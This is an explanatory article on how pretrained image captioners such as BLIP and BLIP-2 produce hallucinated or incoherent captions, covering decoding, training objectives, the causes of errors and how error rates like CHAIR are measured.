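# Hallucinated and incoherent captions from pretrained image captioners such as BLIP, and how to detect them before use

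## How does a captioner such as BLIP turn part of an image into a sentence?

An image captioner is a model that takes an image and writes a description of it, usually one short sentence. Two of the best known come from Salesforce Research. *BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced BLIP (Bootstrapping Language-Image Pre-training) and released its code and weights, and *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced its successor. Both are old for the field, but people still use them. One saved set of BLIP-2 weights (a "checkpoint"), *BLIP-2, OPT-6.7b, fine-tuned on COCO*, was downloaded 284,616 times in a single month from Hugging Face, the company that hosts it. On the same page, Hugging Face warns that BLIP-2 has not been tested in real-world applications and should not be put directly into any. Other software often uses these models' captions as input. For example, a robot's mapping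 program may have the captioner describe an object and then store the sentence as if it were an observation.

The sentence can be hallucinated or incoherent. A hallucinated caption includes content that the image does not support, such as "a cat asleep on a couch" for a photograph of an empty couch. An incoherent caption fails as language, whatever the image shows. For example, a Hugging Face user asked why the large BLIP captioner so often writes "arafed", which is not a word. Hallucinations are harder to notice from the text alone because hallucinated captions usually read well.

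### From a box to a grid of patches

To describe the couch in a robot's photo of a living room, the software first runs an object detector, a model that draws a labelled box around each object it finds. Galliena, Apicella and colleagues (2025) describe such a pipeline in *Embodied Image Captioning*. They used Mask2Former as the detector and limited it to six kinds of household object (couches, potted plants, beds, toilets, televisions and tables), partly because large objects give the captioner enough pixels to work with. They widened each box by 10 pixels on every side so that the crop would keep the object's edges and a strip of background. For their training and test images, they also discarded boxes with a detector confidence below 0.7 or an area under 8,000 pixels.

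The captioner receives only the region crop, which is the part of the image inside the box, without the rest of the room. In this pipeline, it also doesn't receive the detector's label, "couch", so it has to identify the object again from the crop.

BLIP takes a square image of 384 by 384 pixels, so the software next stretches or shrinks every crop to fit. A square crop at the 8,000-pixel minimum is only about 89 pixels across, and enlarging it more than fourfold adds no detail.

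BLIP's image encoder is a vision transformer, a network that treats an image as a sequence of small tiles, or patches. With the default settings in Hugging Face's *BLIP* documentation, it divides the image into 24 × 24 = 576 patches, each 16 pixels wide. The encoder turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers and passes the vectors through twelve layers of self-attention. Each layer updates every vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the others, so the vector for a patch of grey fabric comes to include information about the armrest next to it. An extra vector represents the image as a whole.

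### One token at a time

A second network, the text decoder, writes the caption one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word, and the vocabulary has 30,524 of them. Starting from a marker that opens the sequence, the decoder computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One token is chosen and added to the text, and the process repeats until an end marker is chosen or the caption reaches a length limit, which Li and colleagues set at 20 tokens for BLIP.

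Each step draws on two inputs. Causal self-attention brings in the tokens already written (and none that come later), while cross-attention brings in the patch vectors, weighted according to the current position in the sentence. The probability of a whole caption is then a product. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the standard left-to-right formula for text; a captioner adds the image $I$ as a condition:

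$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T \mid I)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},\, I)$$

Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $T$ is the length of the caption with its end marker included.

Suppose the decoder is given a crop of a grey couch and assigns "a" a probability of 0.8, then "grey" 0.30, then "couch" 0.9, then the end marker 0.5. The caption "a grey couch" has probability 0.8 × 0.30 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.11. If "red" had a probability of 0.35 in place of "grey" at 0.30, and the other probabilities stayed the same, "a red couch" would have a probability of about 0.13 and rank higher. The formula ranks sentences by how likely they are under the model, and no step compares the finished sentence with the picture.

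### Choosing among the possible sentences

The model supplies probabilities, and a separate procedure, the decoding method, picks the tokens. The simplest method, greedy decoding, takes the most likely token at every step. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial captions, extends each by every possible next token, and retains only the best few by total probability. With a beam size of 3, "a red", "a grey" and "a brown" could all survive the second step, and even if "a grey" were behind at that point, a highly probable continuation could put it ahead. Holtzman and colleagues note that finding the single most probable sequence is intractable for these models, which is why people use beam search as an approximation. Li and colleagues used a beam size of 3 to test BLIP's captions and 5 for BLIP-2's.

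Nucleus sampling brings in chance. At each step it takes the smallest set of tokens $V^{(p)}$ whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold $p$,

$$\sum_{w \in V^{(p)}} P(w \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},\, I) \ge p,$$

rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and draws from them at random. Suppose that after "a" the decoder gives "red" 0.35, "grey" 0.30, "brown" 0.20 and "leather" 0.10, with the last 0.05 spread over thousands of other tokens. At $p = 0.9$ the first three reach only 0.85, so "leather" comes in as well and everything else drops out. "Grey" then has a chance of 0.30 / 0.95, a little under one in three. Run the captioner twice on the same crop and the couch may change colour.

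Holtzman and colleagues devised nucleus sampling after finding that the language model GPT-2 fell into repetitive loops under beam search and drifted into gibberish when they sampled from the full distribution. They tested the model on continuing open-ended passages, and expected less trouble in tasks such as translation, where the input tightly limits the output. Captioning is closer to translation, though a blurred crop limits its caption much less than a French sentence limits its English translation. For BLIP, Li and colleagues compared beam search and nucleus sampling for generating training captions. Beam search tended to give safe captions of a kind already common in the dataset. Nucleus sampling gave more varied and surprising captions, but their filter rejected more of them.

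A user can also supply the opening words of a caption, which BLIP's decoder then continues. Without them, the decoder starts from the opening marker alone. Hugging Face's *BLIP* model card for the large captioning checkpoint shows both methods on the same photograph. With the opening "a photography of", the output is "a photography of a woman and her dog". Without it, the output is "a woman sitting on the beach with her dog". Both captions may well be true, but only the second mentions the beach, so three words unrelated to the scene would determine whether a search of stored captions for beaches found the photograph. Li and colleagues started BLIP's captions with "a picture of" because it gave slightly better results, and used "a photo of" for BLIP-2. Captioners also produce such phrases without being prompted. Galliena and colleagues removed "A picture of..." from their captions before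 a language model merged all the captions of an object into one.

The sample code on that model card sets no decoding options, so a developer who copies it gets the library's defaults, which may differ from the settings used for the published scores. Two pipelines that both use BLIP can therefore produce different sentences from the same crop.

### How BLIP learned to do this

BLIP's text network can run in three modes, and Li and colleagues trained all of them together, with one objective for each.

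For the contrastive objective, the model encodes the image and the text separately, each as a vector. Training pulls the two vectors together when the text belongs to the image and pushes them apart when it does not. For the image-text matching objective, the text network attends to the image patches, and the model learns to classify whether the text and image belong together. Random mismatches would be too easy to classify, so training favours wrong pairs whose contrastive vectors are already similar. For example, a photo of a couch is more likely to be paired with a caption about a different couch than with one about a giraffe. The classifier, called the matching head, outputs a match score that measures how well a text fits an image.

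The language modelling objective trains the captioner to assign a higher probability, given by the product above, to the text that came with each training image. In practice, training minimises the negative logarithm of that product, with targets slightly softened so that no token has a target probability of 1. The text encoder and decoder share all their parameters except the self-attention layers, but the captioner does not use the matching head when it generates text. Hugging Face's library provides captioning and matching as separate models, so a pipeline that loads only the captioning model produces a sentence without a match score.

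BLIP's captioning depends on the text that came with its training images. The larger of its two training sets had 129 million images. People wrote the descriptions for roughly one in 600 of these, which came from COCO (113,000 photographs of everyday scenes, with about five captions each) and Visual Genome (100,000 images). The rest came from the web, where the text accompanying an image often doesn't describe it. One web image in the paper came with the words "living in my little white house"; BLIP's own caption for it was "a tiny white flower with a bee in it". Li and colleagues therefore had one copy of the model write new captions for the web images and another filter out any text, old or new, that did not match the image. They then trained a new model on the remaining image-text pairs.

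The last step was fine-tuning, a short round of further training on COCO's captions alone. The captioning weights that most people download have been through this step. Wolfram's *BLIP Image Captioning Nets Trained on MS-COCO Data* describes training on 129 million image-text pairs, then on COCO. When Li and colleagues reported "zero-shot" captioning results for BLIP and BLIP-2, they took models already fine-tuned to write COCO captions and ran them on NoCaps, a test set that includes many objects missing from COCO's captions. Zero-shot captioning therefore means using a trained captioner, without further training, on a kind of image it was not tuned for. A tight crop of a couch from a robot's camera is a fair example, since COCO's captions describe whole photographs.

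Some checkpoints were not given the final round of training on COCO. One example is Hugging Face's *BLIP-2, OPT-6.7b, pre-trained only*, though its earlier training data included COCO.

### How BLIP-2 joins two frozen models

Training a large vision-language system from end to end takes a lot of computation. BLIP-2 avoids most of it by starting from an image encoder and a large language model that other teams had already trained, and freezing both so that their parameters do not change. Because the language model has never processed an image, Li and colleagues connected it to the image encoder with a small transformer of 188 million parameters, called the Querying Transformer or Q-Former.

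The Q-Former holds 32 learned vectors called queries. Cross-attention draws information from the frozen encoder's output into each query. The result is always 32 vectors of 768 numbers, whatever the size of the image. For one of the encoders Li and colleagues tried, the raw output was 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers, so the Q-Former passes on less than a tenth as many numbers. They intended this bottleneck to keep the visual information most relevant to text and drop the rest.

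In the first of two training stages, the Q-Former learned from image-text pairs without the language model, using versions of BLIP's three objectives. During the generation task, the text had no direct access to the image, so all visual information for the caption had to pass through the queries. In the second stage, a single linear layer converted the 32 vectors to the width of the language model's word vectors. These were then placed before the text as a prompt, from which the language model continued. Li and colleagues tried two families of language model, OPT, which predicts the next token, and FlanT5, which reads one part of a text and generates the rest. When they left out the first stage, accuracy at answering questions about images fell substantially with both, and with OPT it got worse as training went on.

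Some of the training text came from BLIP itself. For each web image, Li and colleagues generated ten captions with the large BLIP captioner. They ranked these and the original web text using image-text match scores from CLIP, a separate model that OpenAI trained to pair images with text, and kept the top two.

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an account of vision-language models, describes the design as frozen backbones with a trainable bridge, where only the Q-Former and the projection layers change. That is right for the two stages above, but for the COCO captioning checkpoints, Li and colleagues also unfroze the image encoder. The language model, which writes the sentence, stayed frozen throughout, so BLIP-2's training never adjusted its parameters on captions.

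### The same pipeline with newer models

Most newer captioners are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. Developers have replaced older captioners with them but kept the same steps in the pipeline. *Memory-Augmented Vision-Language Agents for Persistent and Semantically Consistent Object Captioning* (Galliena, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) keeps Mask2Former for collecting its training data and uses Qwen3-VL-2B to caption each box. *RAG-3DSG* (2026), a system for building 3D maps of objects and their relations, prompts a VLM to describe the central object of a crop in a few words.

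The prompt can now supply information that was missing from the crop given to BLIP. *Interpretable Zero-shot Referring Expression Comprehension with Query-driven Scene Graphs* (2026) crops each box and asks LLaVA, another VLM, to caption the object, which the prompt names. This leaves LLaVA less to guess if the name is right, but puts an error in the prompt if it is wrong.

### Scoring a check

An error detector is any method that scores how likely a caption, or part of it, is to be wrong. It is separate from the object detector that drew the box. A very simple error detector would flag captions to which the captioner gave a low probability. In the example above, it would rate "a grey couch" (0.11) as more suspect than "a red couch" (0.13), which is the reverse of the correct ranking.

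The usual measure of an error detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the error detector ranks a random wrong caption as more suspect than a random right one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(\text{wrong}) > s(\text{right})\big),$$

where $s$ is the suspicion score and a tie counts as half. Guessing gets 50% and perfect ranking 100%. Say two wrong captions score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs, the wrong caption has the higher score in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. The figure depends only on the ranking. It does not fix the score at which software should reject a caption, and it stays the same whether one caption in a hundred is wrong or half of them are.

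## Why do these models describe things that are not there, or write nonsense?

A caption can go wrong in at least seven ways:

- It can name an absent object. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, show a caption that seats a woman with a phone on a bench, in a photograph with no bench.
- It can name a near miss. An example in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reads "Two elephants are in a field with water", but one of the animals is a rhino.
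- It can give an object the wrong attribute. Another caption in the 2024 study has a bird eating a "peeled" apple that still has its peel.
- It can get a number wrong. Rawte, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Defining and Quantifying Visual Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, found "There are five people in the image" for a photograph of a larger group.
- It can get a relation wrong. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, report a soccer ball "on a table" that was on the ground.
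- It can misread text. Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning*, ran BLIP on a picture of a Nautica watch, and the caption began with "navitta", apparently a misreading of the brand name.
- It can be incoherent. For a photograph labelled "totem pole", Saifullah, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing in Words*, got this from BLIP: "a picture of a totemologist is sitting on the back of a". The caption stops there.

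These kinds can overlap, as in the soccer-ball caption, which also invents a table. Four student interns labelled 2,000 captions of New York Times photographs for Rawte and colleagues, choosing one kind of hallucination per sentence even where a sentence had two. They agreed well on whether a caption was hallucinated (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement) and almost as well on the kind (0.78). The categories also cover wrong places and identities, such as a caption that misidentified Sam Altman as Sergey Brin.

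Research on causes is narrower, because most of it only counts object words that don't match an image's annotations. By this measure the bench and the rhino are the same kind of error, and errors in colour, number and most relations are missed.

### Visual causes and language causes

BLIP's decoder draws on the image patches and on the words already written, so a wrong word can come from either. Rohrbach and colleagues tried to separate the two by training a pair of extra models, each with half of the information. An image classifier predicted the objects in a picture from the same visual features that the captioner used, without any text. A language model predicted the next word of a COCO caption without the picture. For a hallucinated word $w$ in a caption of image $I$, this gives two scores:

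$$\text{image consistency} = P(w \mid I), \qquad \text{language consistency} = \frac{1}{R(w)}$$

$P$ is the classifier's probability for the object, and $R$ is the word's rank among the language model's guesses. One captioner wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture with no fork. The classifier predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, but the language model's top guess for the last word was "fork", which gives a language consistency of 1. A word in fourth place would have scored 1/4. The captioner therefore seems to have added the fork because the rest of the sentence made the word likely.

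Rohrbach and colleagues then removed or simplified parts of a captioner called TopDown and scored each version. The full model named an absent object in 10.8% of its captions, according to CHAIR, a measure that compares object words with annotations. Without its attention mechanism, the rate was 14.2%. It rose to 25.7% when they also replaced the map of visual features, which records where things are, with a single summary of the picture. The versions that hallucinated least tended to make mistakes like the classifier's, while those that hallucinated most tended to make mistakes like the language model's. In the simplest version, errors resembled the language model's early in training and the classifier's later, which suggests that the captioner learned to write fluently before it learned to use the picture.

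This separation is imperfect because a classifier trained on COCO can itself learn that forks often appear with broccoli. An error that fits the image model may therefore still reflect which objects usually occur together. These captioners were also small recurrent networks, a design that predates BLIP's.

Dai and colleagues have more direct evidence for visual causes, because they changed the image encoder and kept the same text decoder. With an encoder that used patches 32 pixels wide, 17.9% of captions for COCO test images named an absent object. With an encoder of almost the same size that used 16-pixel patches, 14.7% did. On NoCaps images of objects outside COCO's categories, the rate fell from 46.8% to 42.3%. Both encoders had learned from the same image-text pairs, so the smaller patches probably account for the improvement.

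BLIP already uses 16-pixel patches, but these can't help much with a small crop. When software enlarges an 89-pixel crop to 384 pixels, each patch covers fewer than four pixels of the original in each direction.

Lost context may also contribute. Dai and colleagues also tested encoders that pass on only the objects an object detector has found. The better one had a hallucination rate of 12.9% on COCO and 41.1% on the unfamiliar NoCaps images. An encoder that covered the whole image had a similar rate on COCO (13.2%) but a lower one on NoCaps (36.6%), though it was also several times larger. Dai and colleagues suggest that detection errors do more damage when the decoder has less context. Cropping an image to one region removes context in much the same way, but they did not test crops.

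The published BLIP models did much better than these experimental ones. The large BLIP captioner named an absent object in 8.8% of its captions for COCO images and 10.5% for the unfamiliar NoCaps images. For VinVL Base, which was trained on 6.5 million pairs to BLIP's 129 million, the rate rose from 10.0% to 21.2%. The two models also differ in design, but the comparison fits the idea that captioners hallucinate less when they are trained on more kinds of object.

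### Words and objects that go together

Hallucinations caused by learned language patterns tend to involve the same objects and words. Across the captioners that Rohrbach and colleagues tested, furniture made up 20% to 50% of hallucinated objects, and the dining table was the most common hallucination in all but one. The words "sitting" and "top" often came before it, since people sit at tables and things sit on top of them. Similarly, "kitchen" often came before a hallucinated sink, and "laying" before a hallucinated bed. Hallucinations were also associated with objects that were in the image. Hallucinated laptops tended to appear with real cats, and hallucinated chairs with real dogs.

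If captioners rely on such pairings, they should do worse when the pairings change. Rohrbach and colleagues tested this with a version of COCO in which no pair of objects in the test captions had occurred together in the training captions. TopDown's hallucination rate was 11.3%, up from 8.4% in their main comparison. It was 12.1% when some kinds of object were left out of training.

One hallucinated object can also lead to another, because each word in a caption depends on the earlier ones. For example, a model that invents a dog could then invent a frisbee. Researchers blocked TopDown from naming any absent object and compared the results with its ordinary captions. After a hallucinated word, the rest of the sentence was different 47.3% of the time. However, a caption with an error may still contain true information that a safer caption lacks. In one case, TopDown wrongly called an animal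 a cat but correctly mentioned a frisbee, while the blocked version wrote "A black and white animal laying on the ground" and left the frisbee out.

In these captions, which averaged nine words, hallucinated objects came at about the sixth word. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Sun, Atarashi and colleagues, 2025) found that inaccurate content also became more common towards the end in 16,000 longer captions from InstructBLIP, a descendant of BLIP-2. Position alone doesn't prove that language causes the hallucinations, because a captioner may mention large, obvious objects first and doubtful ones later.

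Sun and colleagues therefore measured how much each token depended on the picture. They had the VLM LLaVA-1.5-7B describe an image, then fed the same description back through the model without the image. At each position this gave two probability distributions for the next token, $P$ with the image and $Q$ without it. They compared these using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M=\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

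where $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)=\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)}$. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. Suppose "grey" and "red" are the only options for a couch. If adding the image raises "grey" from 0.1 to 0.9, the divergence is 0.53. If it raises "grey" only from 0.5 to 0.6, the divergence is about 0.007, and the model would have written much the same thing without the picture.

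Many tokens had low divergence. The image mattered most at the beginning of the description and at the start of some later sentences, and the preceding text largely determined the rest. Sun and colleagues plot this for only one image, a room of young men playing a video game. Low divergence does not by itself indicate an error, because some words are likely whatever the picture shows, such as "of" after "a couple".

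In their second experiment, they extracted the objects from 500 of LLaVA's descriptions and asked the same model, as a yes-or-no question, whether each one was in the image. In about 10% of cases, the model answered that the object it had described was not there. The combined output of three object detectors usually matched the "no". In those cases, the model could apparently get the right answer from the image, and the error arose when it wrote the description.

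Results from a small classifier trained to flag hallucinated tokens support this. Using only LLaVA's internal state from the run without the image, the classifier reached an F1 score (a balance of missed errors and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) of 0.64 on inaccurate tokens. It reached 0.66 with the state from the run with the image, and 0.72 with the difference between the two states. So the text alone predicted many of the errors, although the labels came from automatic detectors and often marked a whole sentence as wrong because of one object.

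It is unclear how far this applies to BLIP. LLaVA's descriptions averaged 89 words in the main test, so the words already written could outweigh the image far more than they could in a ten-word caption. Rohrbach and colleagues' results suggest that the same thing happens in short captions, but none of these studies ran the with-and-without-image comparison on BLIP.

### What the training rewards

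Ordinary caption training rewards only the words that a person wrote about the picture. The decoder therefore gets the same penalty for putting some probability on a mirror that isn't there as for putting it on a real lamp that the person didn't mention.

Some captioners then go through self-critical training, which rewards resemblance to human captions more directly. The captioner writes sentences, and reinforcement learning favours those with a high CIDEr score, which measures how many phrases a caption shares with people's captions of the same image. A hallucinated caption can score higher than a correct one. The caption with the invented bench scored 0.87, while the correct caption "A woman is talking on a cell phone" scored 0.54.

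The table's TopDown and FC results are from Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), and its VinVL and OFA results are from Dai and colleagues (2022).

| Captioner | Test images | CIDEr, before and after | Captions with an absent object, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC | COCO | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4% → 14.4% |
| TopDown | COCO | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4% → 13.6% |
| VinVL Base | NoCaps, unfamiliar objects | 83.1 → 87.5 | 21.2% → 32.1% |
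| OFA Large | COCO | 140.5 → 149.5 | 8.9% → 8.1% |
| OFA Large | NoCaps, unfamiliar objects | 103.2 → 113.1 | 10.2% → 12.4% |

CIDEr went up every time, and hallucination usually did too, especially on unfamiliar images. In an example from Dai and colleagues, OFA wrote "A dresser with a bunch of drawers on it" before this training, and afterwards it added a mirror that wasn't there. Guessing at more detail raises the CIDEr score if the guesses match the human captions often enough.

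The CIDEr stage of training can cause hallucination, but it is not the cause of BLIP's. Dai and colleagues list both BLIP captioners they tested as trained without that stage.

A different reward can instead reduce hallucination. Rohrbach and colleagues tested a captioner trained against a second network, which was trained to distinguish its captions from human ones. Compared with ordinary training, the share of captions mentioning an absent object fell from 10.7% to 8.2%. CIDEr also fell, from 100.4 to 79.3, so choosing between the two models by CIDEr would have favored the one that hallucinated more.

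Dai and colleagues found that BLIP's contrastive and matching objectives barely reduce hallucination, even though they teach the model to tell fitting text from unfitting text. Their baseline named an absent object in 11.6% of COCO captions, and the rate was 11.7% after pre-training with the contrastive objective. A version that compared individual words with individual image patches lowered the rate to 11.3%, but adding the matching task, with deliberately similar wrong pairs, raised it back to 11.7%. They attribute this to the objectives mostly judging an image and a sentence as wholes, while the decoder has to get each word right.

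They had more success hiding every object word in a caption and training the model to restore those words. Adding this objective to ordinary caption training on the same web data cut the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 10.9% to 9.0%. Hiding random words instead made almost no difference.

Training on image regions seems a natural next step, particularly for software that captions crops. *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* tests this training with VLMs built on three language models. Some versions learned only from captions and questions. Others also learned one or both of two region tasks. The first was to draw a box for a description and describe the contents of a box, and the second was to write captions with box coordinates after each object.

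The region tasks had little or no effect on hallucination in ordinary captions. On Objects365, a dataset with 365 kinds of object, using both tasks together changed the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image from 14.5% to 12.5% with Llama-3, from 13.0% to 12.3% with Phi-3, and from 12.4% to 12.6% with Vicuna. On COCO, the changes were smaller and went in both directions. Combining the two tasks clearly made the models better at locating objects than the box task alone did, so what they learned about regions did not fully carry over to their captions.

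Making the model give a bounding box for each object as it wrote helped slightly, but the captions then mentioned fewer objects. The model also made some confident mistakes. It described a woman who wasn't there and gave a box for her, and it placed a box accurately around a rhino but labelled it "elephant".

These results don't rule out a benefit at larger scale, since the researchers trained on less data than many VLM developers use. They also measured only captions of whole images, so a captioner trained on crops might still describe crops better. Dai and colleagues did see a benefit from pre-training on Visual Genome, whose short descriptions each cover one aspect of a picture. It lowered their baseline's hallucination rate on COCO from 11.6% to 9.8%. But the baseline had no earlier caption training beyond COCO, and part of the improvement came from naming slightly fewer objects.

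### Web text and nonsense

Noisy web text has a mixed effect on hallucination, although it seems an obvious cause. When Dai and colleagues pre-trained their decoder on three million image-text pairs from the web, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object on unfamiliar NoCaps images fell from 33.5% without pre-training to 14.5%. Pre-training on Visual Genome's descriptions, which people wrote specifically to describe images, lowered it to 13.9%. The web text presumably helped because it covers so many kinds of object.

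The harm from web text is easier to see in a caption's wording. Nguyen and colleagues captioned web images with BLIP-2 before and after its fine-tuning on COCO, without giving either version the text that accompanied the images online.

| Text with the image online | BLIP-2 before COCO tuning | BLIP-2 after COCO tuning |
|---|---|---|
| "2003 Mercedes-Benz C240 sedan, Leather, MUST BE SEEN" | "2002 mercedes-benz c-class for sale" | "a blue mercedes benz car parked in a parking lot ..." |
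| "10840 SW 126th St photo067" | "3344 sw 7th st, palm beach" | "a house with a pool from above, with a yard" |
| "Der Lieferumfang" (German for the contents of a package) | "samsung galaxy s10e review ..." | "wireless charging case and remote control, both packaged in the box" |
| "productivity, productivity, productivity" | "buy and sell truck parts" | "a white truck with a cover on it drives along a highway" |

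The untuned model had learned what people tend to write next to such pictures. Captions for cars often include model years and "for sale", and captions for aerial views of houses often include addresses. The address is the most troubling because it is specific, looks like data and has no basis in the image. A program that stores captions as facts would probably not reject it.

Fine-tuning on COCO mostly replaces this web style with plain description, but it also makes the captions less varied. Across a million captions, the number of distinct three-word sequences fell from 2.72 million to 1.97 million. The fine-tuned BLIP still captioned the truck picture "drivers guide to the truck industry", and a drawing of a dragon "chinese dragon coloring pages dragon coloring pages for adults to print coloring pages". For a picture of a name tag, it wrote "there are no pictures here to provide a caption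 for". That reads like a note from a human annotator whose image had failed to load. If so, the hand-written training captions are noisy too.

The same captions often repeat words or phrases. Fine-tuned BLIP described a loading screen as "the qaoo loading logo is shown above the qaoo loading logo", and fine-tuned BLIP-2 wrote "nautica men's men's chronograph". Holtzman and colleagues found repetitive loops mainly under beam search, but Nguyen and colleagues used random sampling from the 50 most likely tokens, so changing the decoding method may not stop the repetition. However, Nguyen and colleagues drew their examples at random from a difficult set of images whose web text fitted poorly. Many of these images were logos, buttons and product shots, unlike the everyday scenes in COCO.

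A fixed opening can also make a caption incoherent. All the BLIP captions that Saifullah and colleagues show begin with "a picture of", and one reads "a picture of there are three people standing together in a lab". BLIP often starts captions with "there are", and it seems to have done so here even after the fixed opening.

"Totemologist" is a different kind of failure. BLIP's vocabulary includes pieces of words, so the decoder can assemble a word that no one has written, in this case plausibly by adding a common ending to "totem". The caption is still partly right, since the photograph did show a totem pole. Saifullah and colleagues deliberately produced a more extreme version. They left BLIP's weights unchanged and trained an artificial prompt so that the output words would help a classifier identify the image. For an image of a man in military gear, the output was mostly the word "rifle"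 repeated. This incoherent text still carried accurate information about the images, and a classifier using it was right 67.1% of the time, compared with 42.8% using BLIP's normal captions.

The non-word "arafed" recurs in captions. The original complaint on Hugging Face is titled "Why does it generates arafed so much ?". A typical example is "arafed woman in a black and white outfit with a bell", from a collection of image prompts on Hugging Face that may or may not have used BLIP. It appears where "a" or "an" would normally go, and the rest reads like an ordinary caption.

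The cause of "araffe" and its variant spellings in BLIP captions is not established. Users in a forum thread titled *I see the word “araffe” pop up a lot* suggest a misspelt "giraffe", the Welsh word "araf" (slow), and CARAFE, the name of an image-processing method. They offer no evidence, and their suggestions contradict each other. Searching BLIP's training captions for these spellings would at least show whether the model copied them or generated them itself.

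## How often are the captions wrong?

Published error rates for the same captioner can differ almost twentyfold. For BLIP-2's captions of COCO photographs, one team found that 1.7% of the objects were wrong, and another found 33%. Most of the gap comes from what each team counted as an error.

### Counting absent objects

The most common measure is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It has a version per object and a version per caption:

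$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Suppose a captioner writes three captions, which mention 2, 3 and 5 objects. The first mentions only objects that are in the image, but the other two each mention one that isn't. The rate of absent objects is 20% per object (2/10), while the rate of captions with an absent object is 67% (2/3). The per-object rate is relevant to software that stores each object separately, and the per-caption rate to software that stores whole sentences.

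To compute either one, a script looks up each word of the caption in a list of synonyms for COCO's 80 kinds of object. "Player", for example, counts as a person, and the script must not count "hot dog" as a dog. It then treats an object as absent only if the object appears in neither COCO's object labels for that image nor the captions that people wrote for it.

Rohrbach and colleagues found that hallucination rates came out too high when they used only COCO's object labels or only people's captions. COCO's annotators labelled dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call "table" in captions, and people's captions leave out many objects that the annotators labelled.

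Between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions from the 2018 models named an absent object. Dai and colleagues found that 8.8% of BLIP-large's captions on COCO did so, and that 4.7% of the objects it named were absent. The rates for BLIP-base were similar, at 8.9% and 4.9%.

However, Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, got much lower figures for BLIP-large with the same measure and test images: 3.5% of captions and 2.3% of objects. The captions were probably similar, since their CIDEr scores were close (138.4, against 136.7 for Dai and colleagues). The gap more likely comes from how the two teams ran CHAIR, such as which synonyms or annotations they used. Depending on the team, BLIP-large names an absent object in one caption out of 11 or one out of 29.

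### Counting every object that does not match

In *HalCECE*, Lymperaiou, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) used a much stricter rule. They tested captioners on about 2,170 photographs in both COCO's validation set and Visual Genome. People have recorded the objects in each photograph, and the relations between them, in a scene graph. A parser extracted the objects and relations from each caption in the same form.

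Their method then finds the cheapest set of edits that would make the caption's objects match the image's. Three kinds of edit count as errors:

- **Replacement:** the caption mentions a chair, but the image has a sofa.
- **Generalisation:** the caption mentions a girl, but the annotators recorded a woman, so the caption is too specific.
- **Deletion:** the caption mentions a soda, and nothing in the image corresponds to it.

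A caption that calls a pizza "food" is not wrong under this rule, and neither is one that leaves an object out.

The penalty for each change comes from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, from "entity" at the top down to specific kinds of thing. The penalty for replacing one object with another is the number of steps between them. For deleting an object, it is the number of steps from that object to the top, which is usually more.

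The table gives the average share of a caption's objects that were wrong. GiT is a Microsoft captioner, and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model dates from October 2024.

| Captioner | Objects per caption | All errors | Replaced | Too specific | No counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-base | 2.53 | 34.3% | 27.9% | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| BLIP-base, prompted | 3.23 | 58.5% | 32.7% | 2.8% | 23.1% |
| BLIP-large | 3.63 | 39.2% | 29.6% | 3.5% | 6.1% |
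| BLIP-large, prompted | 4.22 | 53.0% | 31.3% | 2.5% | 19.3% |
| BLIP-2 with FlanT5 | 2.57 | 33.1% | 25.7% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| BLIP-2 with OPT | 2.78 | 33.3% | 26.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| GiT-large | 1.74 | 25.4% | 20.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| GiT-large, tuned on COCO | 3.15 | 33.9% | 27.1% | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, up to 10 words | 3.35 | 47.2% | 34.6% | 5.4% | 7.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20–30 words | 6.85 | 58.9% | 40.6% | 2.5% | 15.8% |

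These totals greatly overstate how often captioners invent things. Most of the errors are replacements, such as Lymperaiou and colleagues' example of "daybed" for "couch", which few people would call a hallucination. Objects with no counterpart in the image make up only about 4% for BLIP-2 and for BLIP-base without a prompt.

But 4% is probably too low. The method usually penalizes replacement less than deletion, so it can pair an invented object with a real one that the caption left out. For example, it might pair an invented fork with an unmentioned spoon and count that as a replacement. Many real objects are available for such pairings, because the paper's coverage figures imply roughly 19 recorded objects per image and BLIP-base mentions two or three.

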